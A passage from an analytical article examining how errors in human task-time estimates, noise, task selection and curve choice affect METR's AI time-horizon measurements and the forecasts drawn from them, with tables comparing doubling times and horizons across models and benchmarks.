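The same error therefore matters less over a wider range of lengths. METR uses this argument in its January note to defend the long-run trend. Its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that varies with length should hardly affect the doubling time. If METR overstated its longest tasks by a factor of 2 relative to its shortest, γ would be 1.08, and a measured doubling time of 7 months would correspond to a true one of about 7.5 months.

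Recent growth is much easier to misjudge because it covers a narrower range. The longest measured horizon rose from about 2 hours with OpenAI's o3 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 roughly ten months later, which implies a doubling every 3.9 months. If METR's 12-hour tasks really take six hours and its two-hour tasks really take two, the doubling time was 6.3 months, and most of the apparent speed-up disappears. METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out this risk, according to the January note. Most long tasks have no baselines, so a shared error in their estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

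### What an error does to a forecast date

An error in the time-horizon level shifts a forecast by a fixed number of doublings. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which shifts the forecast by 23 months if horizons double every seven months, or by 12 months if they double every 3.6 months, the recent rate.

| Error in every task length | Doublings | Shift at 7 months per doubling | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling |
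|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.25 | 0.3 | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |
| Factor of 2 | 1 | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| Factor of 10 | 3.3 | 23 months | 12 months |

An error in the growth rate affects every future doubling, so it matters more for distant forecasts. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A working month of 167 hours was eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. Halving o1's horizon would delay the forecast date by 0.6 years, while making the doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

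As models have improved, the horizon's current level has become a large part of the uncertainty about when they will reach a one-month horizon. If the best horizon is now 40 hours, a working month is two doublings away, or about seven months at the recent rate. Halving the 40-hour estimate would add 3.6 months to that forecast, and making the doubling time twice as long would add seven. The growth rate still accounts for most of the uncertainty in longer forecasts.

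### Labels that made growth look twice as fast

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, is a real case of γ above 1. Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons on it from the time bands that OpenAI's developers had assigned. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

The SWE-bench labels are estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who already knows the code. When METR's contractors tried a few of the issues, the easiest took far longer than their labels implied, but the longer ones did not. Using the labels therefore made time horizons much too short for weak models, which could solve only the easiest issues.

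| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes | 0.8 |

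A line fitted to the logarithms of these horizons has a slope, γ, of 2.0, so each doubling of the horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to two doublings on SWE-bench. The ratio of the two doubling times, 143 to 70, is also about 2.0.

Errors in the labels are large enough to explain the whole difference. Between the two bands that METR checked, the assumed length rose 31-fold, from 3.9 to 120 minutes, while the contractors' average time rose only fourfold, from 32.9 to 131.6 minutes. This gives a γ of about 2.5, which would lengthen the doubling time from 70 days to 173.

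However, that calculation rests on seven attempts at six issues, and Kwa and colleagues offer the labels only as a possible explanation. They took the SWE-bench results from the benchmark's official repository instead of running the models themselves, so differences in the agents' software may have affected the results. GPT-4o and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost the same horizon on SWE-bench, but on METR's tasks Sonnet's is twice as long. The models may also have memorised some of the fixes.

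Defenders of METR's trend often point out that other benchmarks also show exponential growth. In a comment on Transformer's site, Witkin replies that these benchmarks share METR's weaknesses because annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on them.

SWE-bench supports Witkin's objection to guessed task times, but only as it applies to the growth rate. If the true horizon grows exponentially, stretching the logarithmic time scale by a constant factor γ produces another exponential with a different doubling time. Agreement between benchmarks is therefore better evidence that growth is exponential than that METR's rate is correct.

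### Best, worst and noisy baselines

Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with several other ways of choosing human times. One version used only the baseliners whose abilities they were most confident in. Two others kept only tasks with at least two baselines, one using the fastest time for each task and the other the slowest. The researchers describe the results as largely robust but don't give a doubling time for each version. They ran these checks on a slightly earlier form of the analysis, with somewhat different baselines.

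The γ formula explains why choosing the fastest or slowest person should mainly change the level. If individual times vary by a factor of 2, the fastest of three people typically takes 0.56 times as long as the average person, and the slowest takes 1.8 times as long. Switching from the fastest to the slowest more than triples every task length.

The growth rate changes only if the number of baselines varies with task length. Suppose the shortest tasks have three successful baselines each and the longest have two. The fastest of two people is slower on average than the fastest of three, so the long tasks look about 1.2 times too long relative to the short ones. Between one minute and eight hours, that gives a γ of only 1.03.

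These checks can't detect an error that affects everyone who attempted a task. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, both the fastest and the slowest times on those tasks would be too short.

Kwa and colleagues also tested the effect of random errors by multiplying every task length by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of baseline times. They did this 10,000 times and looked at when models would reach a one-month horizon. METR reported in its January note that the noise had minimal impact on the results.

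ErnestScribbler tested more of the human data in November 2026. One analysis carried the uncertainty in task lengths through to the horizons and the doubling time, and a separate one accounted for failed attempts.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. For a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is at most 11 days. The levels moved much more:

| Change to the human times | Effect on horizons | Equivalent progress at 3.6 months per doubling |
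|---|---|---|
| A systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 4.3 months |
| Counting failed attempts | 28–47% longer | 1.3 to 2 months |

The failures barely affect the growth rate because they lengthen all the horizons by similar percentages. If 28% and 47% are the smallest and largest increases for any model, they differ by only a fifth of a doubling, which is small compared with the many doublings since 2019.

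The bias that ErnestScribbler could not test, in which stronger baseliners got the harder tasks, would make progress look too slow. Suppose the people timed on 12-hour tasks were twice as fast as those timed on two-hour tasks, so that the slower group would need 24 hours for a 12-hour task. A time horizon that appeared to rise from 2 to 12 hours in ten months would then have risen from 2 to 24 hours by the slower group's pace, and its doubling time would be 2.8 months instead of 3.9. Over the whole range of METR's tasks, the same twofold error would only reduce a 7-month doubling time to about 6.5 months.

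### Few tasks at the top of the scale

*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, points out that few tasks determined that year's results. The best models' horizons were between one and four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the six two-to-four-hour tasks, most of which the post's author believes came from cybersecurity contests. Those failures pulled the model's horizon down to 59 minutes.

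The post argues that because METR had published descriptions of the tasks, a company could lengthen its model's time horizon by training it on such contests. A company could do this without meaning to, since cybersecurity and machine learning are skills that AI companies want to improve anyway. The post doesn't accuse any company of doing it deliberately.

METR's March note also treats the choice of tasks as the biggest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in each direction. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of four RE-Bench tasks on which it did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

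| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All tasks capped at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The lowest of these figures is close to the bottom of METR's 95% interval. Fitting other reasonable success curves shortened recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR had also just fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the fix reduced some recent horizons by up to 20%.

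The noise correction starts from METR's measurements of its own errors. About 80% of individual baselines fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 4. METR measured the figure for estimates on tasks that later received a baseline.

With that much noise, the longest recorded task lengths are probably too long on average. The suite has no even longer tasks to balance them, so noise tends to lengthen the estimated horizons of the strongest models.

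METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to the horizon with no noise. The estimate is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contained raised Opus 4.6's horizon by between 0% and 150%.

The correction had little effect on models before Opus 4.5, so noise mainly exaggerates recent growth. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is 36% shorter than measured, as the correction suggests, the doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.6 rises from 3.9 months to about 5.2.

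*How to game the METR plot* also suggests that the logistic formula itself may produce the exponential trend. Its author could reproduce the trend from each model's overall score and the list of task lengths, without knowing which tasks it had solved. A METR employee replied that other curves also give exponential growth. The employee thinks the trend arises because METR's task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the models' scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another reader estimated success rates using only tasks of similar length and found a similar trend with wider intervals.

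These replies answer the objection to the formula. They also show that a steady rise in scores becomes exponential growth only when the scores are converted into the hours that tasks take humans.

### 80% horizons and the shape of the trend

The 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to anyone who needs reliable work, but it depends much more on how task difficulty varies. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, so an 80% horizon can have two meanings. The *typical* horizon is the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length.

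A hypothetical agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a steep success curve, with a β of 1.1 per doubling of task length. Its typical 80% horizon is 100 minutes. If a third of the tasks at each length are as hard for AI as tasks eight times longer, and another third are as easy as tasks eight times shorter, the marginal 80% horizon falls to 34 minutes. The agent already succeeds on nearly all tasks of typical difficulty at that length, so its gains on the easy tasks are too small to offset its losses on the hard ones. The 50% horizon stays at 4 hours because the gains and losses balance there.

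The post claimed that METR reported typical horizons and that marginal horizons were about ten times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while the post's model gave a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes.

METR researchers replied that their method is closer to the marginal definition, because each fitted curve includes all the easy and hard tasks at a given length. The post's author agreed that METR's horizons were not typical but doubted that they were marginal. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long. The statistician suspected that the post's model had treated errors in METR's estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

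That explanation is plausible because the errors in METR's estimates are large. METR's March note also suggests that noise makes its 80% horizons too short, perhaps by 20%. But two careful models disagree so much that the level of any 80% horizon deserves little trust. According to the post, the choice between typical and marginal horizons mostly changes the level and moves forecasts by no more than about a year.

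*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's formula to mathematical problems and also considers a simpler rule, in which each extra minute of work multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. Under this rule, the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. METR's 50% horizons are four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so success on its tasks falls more gradually with task length than the rule predicts. A mixture of easy and hard tasks at each length would have that effect.

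The shape of the growth trend is even harder to determine. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four different shapes fitted METR's data up to GPT-5.2 about equally well. The 50% horizon would reach one month in September 2028 with steady exponential growth and in November 2027 with accelerating growth, but would almost never reach it if the curve levels off.

Errors in the human times could make these shapes even harder to tell apart. If evaluators overestimate the times for 10-hour tasks slightly and for 100-hour tasks a lot, γ rises with task length, and steady growth looks like it is accelerating. If they underestimate the times by more as tasks get longer, accelerating growth looks steady.

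### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The formula for γ assumes that correctly measured human time reliably indicates difficulty. That assumption fails for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rose with human time. A 20-minute task, for example, was hardly more difficult for AI than a 4-minute one.

Horizons in this range are therefore hard to estimate. A small improvement in ability, or a small error, can move a model from the lower end to the upper end. Six of the models Nguyen and Fithian studied had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes on METR's measure. Fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line changed several of those horizons considerably and moved some outside METR's 95% intervals.

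Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model from its results, without converting the score into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from their own flexible curve did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how much models have improved, even where the minutes on its axis are wrong.

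Another flat stretch could lie beyond 30 hours, where the older data stopped. The suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 includes tasks of up to 200 hours. If 200-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 50-hour ones, models could pass through that range quickly with little real improvement. A steep stretch would have the opposite effect. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the time-to-difficulty curve alongside the horizons, because a straight-line fit would hide both flat and steep stretches.

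### Is human time the right scale?

Some critics think human time is the wrong measure even when evaluators record it perfectly. *METR Time Horizon 2.0*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies METR's method to Microsoft Excel. On its author's 23 tasks, Excel has a 50% horizon of 54 working weeks. Its 80% horizon is 6.5 hours, more than double that of Claude Mythos Preview.

A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* makes the same point about calculators. People take much longer to multiply long numbers than short ones, while a calculator can multiply both unless the answer has too many digits for it to handle.

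METR's method does provide some warning in such cases. At 40 hours a week, Excel's 50% horizon of 54 weeks is about 330 times as long as its 80% horizon of 6.5 hours, whereas METR's 50% horizons are typically only four to six times as long as its 80% horizons. Excel's gap is so wide because its success rate hardly falls as tasks take people longer, which makes human time a poor predictor of what Excel can do. Human time predicts the success of AI models on METR's suite much better, and its logarithm explains 83% of the variation in their average success rates across tasks.

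That figure depends partly on the very short SWAA tasks. When a reader removed them, the figure fell to about 51%, although the slope hardly changed. One of the original paper's authors replied that some fall is inevitable, because a narrower range of task lengths leaves more of the variation to other causes. If every task took 47 minutes, human time could explain none of the variation. That is correct, but it also means human time is a weaker guide to which of two tasks of similar length an agent will fail.

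Kwa and colleagues changed a task that involved searching through files for a fact. They scrambled the file and folder names and removed a clue from the instructions. This more than doubled the time people took, from 24 to 53 minutes, but made the task easier for o1, whose success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The clue had misled o1 into searching for the phrase "AR report" when the document called itself the "ARA report". Without the clue, o1 searched more broadly.

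Models also tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. After Kwa and colleagues accounted for task length, different models' successes and failures still had an average correlation of 0.38, so something other than human time makes these tasks easy or hard for AI in general. One possibility is messiness, such as unclear goals or a situation that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted, but they improved at similar rates on messy and tidy ones. However, none of METR's tasks scored above 8 on a 16-point messiness scale, so this is weak evidence about the messiest real work.

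A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* doubted that a model with twice the horizon was twice as capable. The commenter noted that Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly twice as long, and thought that converting scores into hours made a modest gain look dramatic.

The paper's author answered that people naturally think of a complex task as several simpler ones, so a steady rise in complexity multiplies the time needed, but agreed that doubling the horizon need not make a model twice as useful. A person might step in half as often, but each problem would take longer to fix because the model had written more code. The author would not be surprised if a doubled horizon sped up long projects by only about 1.2 times.

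*The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether time horizons make sense as a measure of people. It argues that Isaac Newton was far more productive than other scientists, but that a longer time horizon doesn't seem to describe the difference. Horizons can still rank AI models on software tasks despite this objection. The objection matters more for forecasts about scientific discovery, because a problem that no ordinary expert could solve in any amount of time has no length on METR's scale.

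METR itself calls human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty. Its January note mentions OpenAI's finding that the price of a SWE-Lancer job doesn't correlate with a model's success. Price should be a reasonable guide to an engineer's hours, and the note's author doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

An ability score like Nguyen and Fithian's avoids the problem because it is calculated from the models' results, without human completion times. But an employer can't use the score alone to judge whether a model is ready for an hour's work or a week's. That would still require testing the model on jobs of known length.
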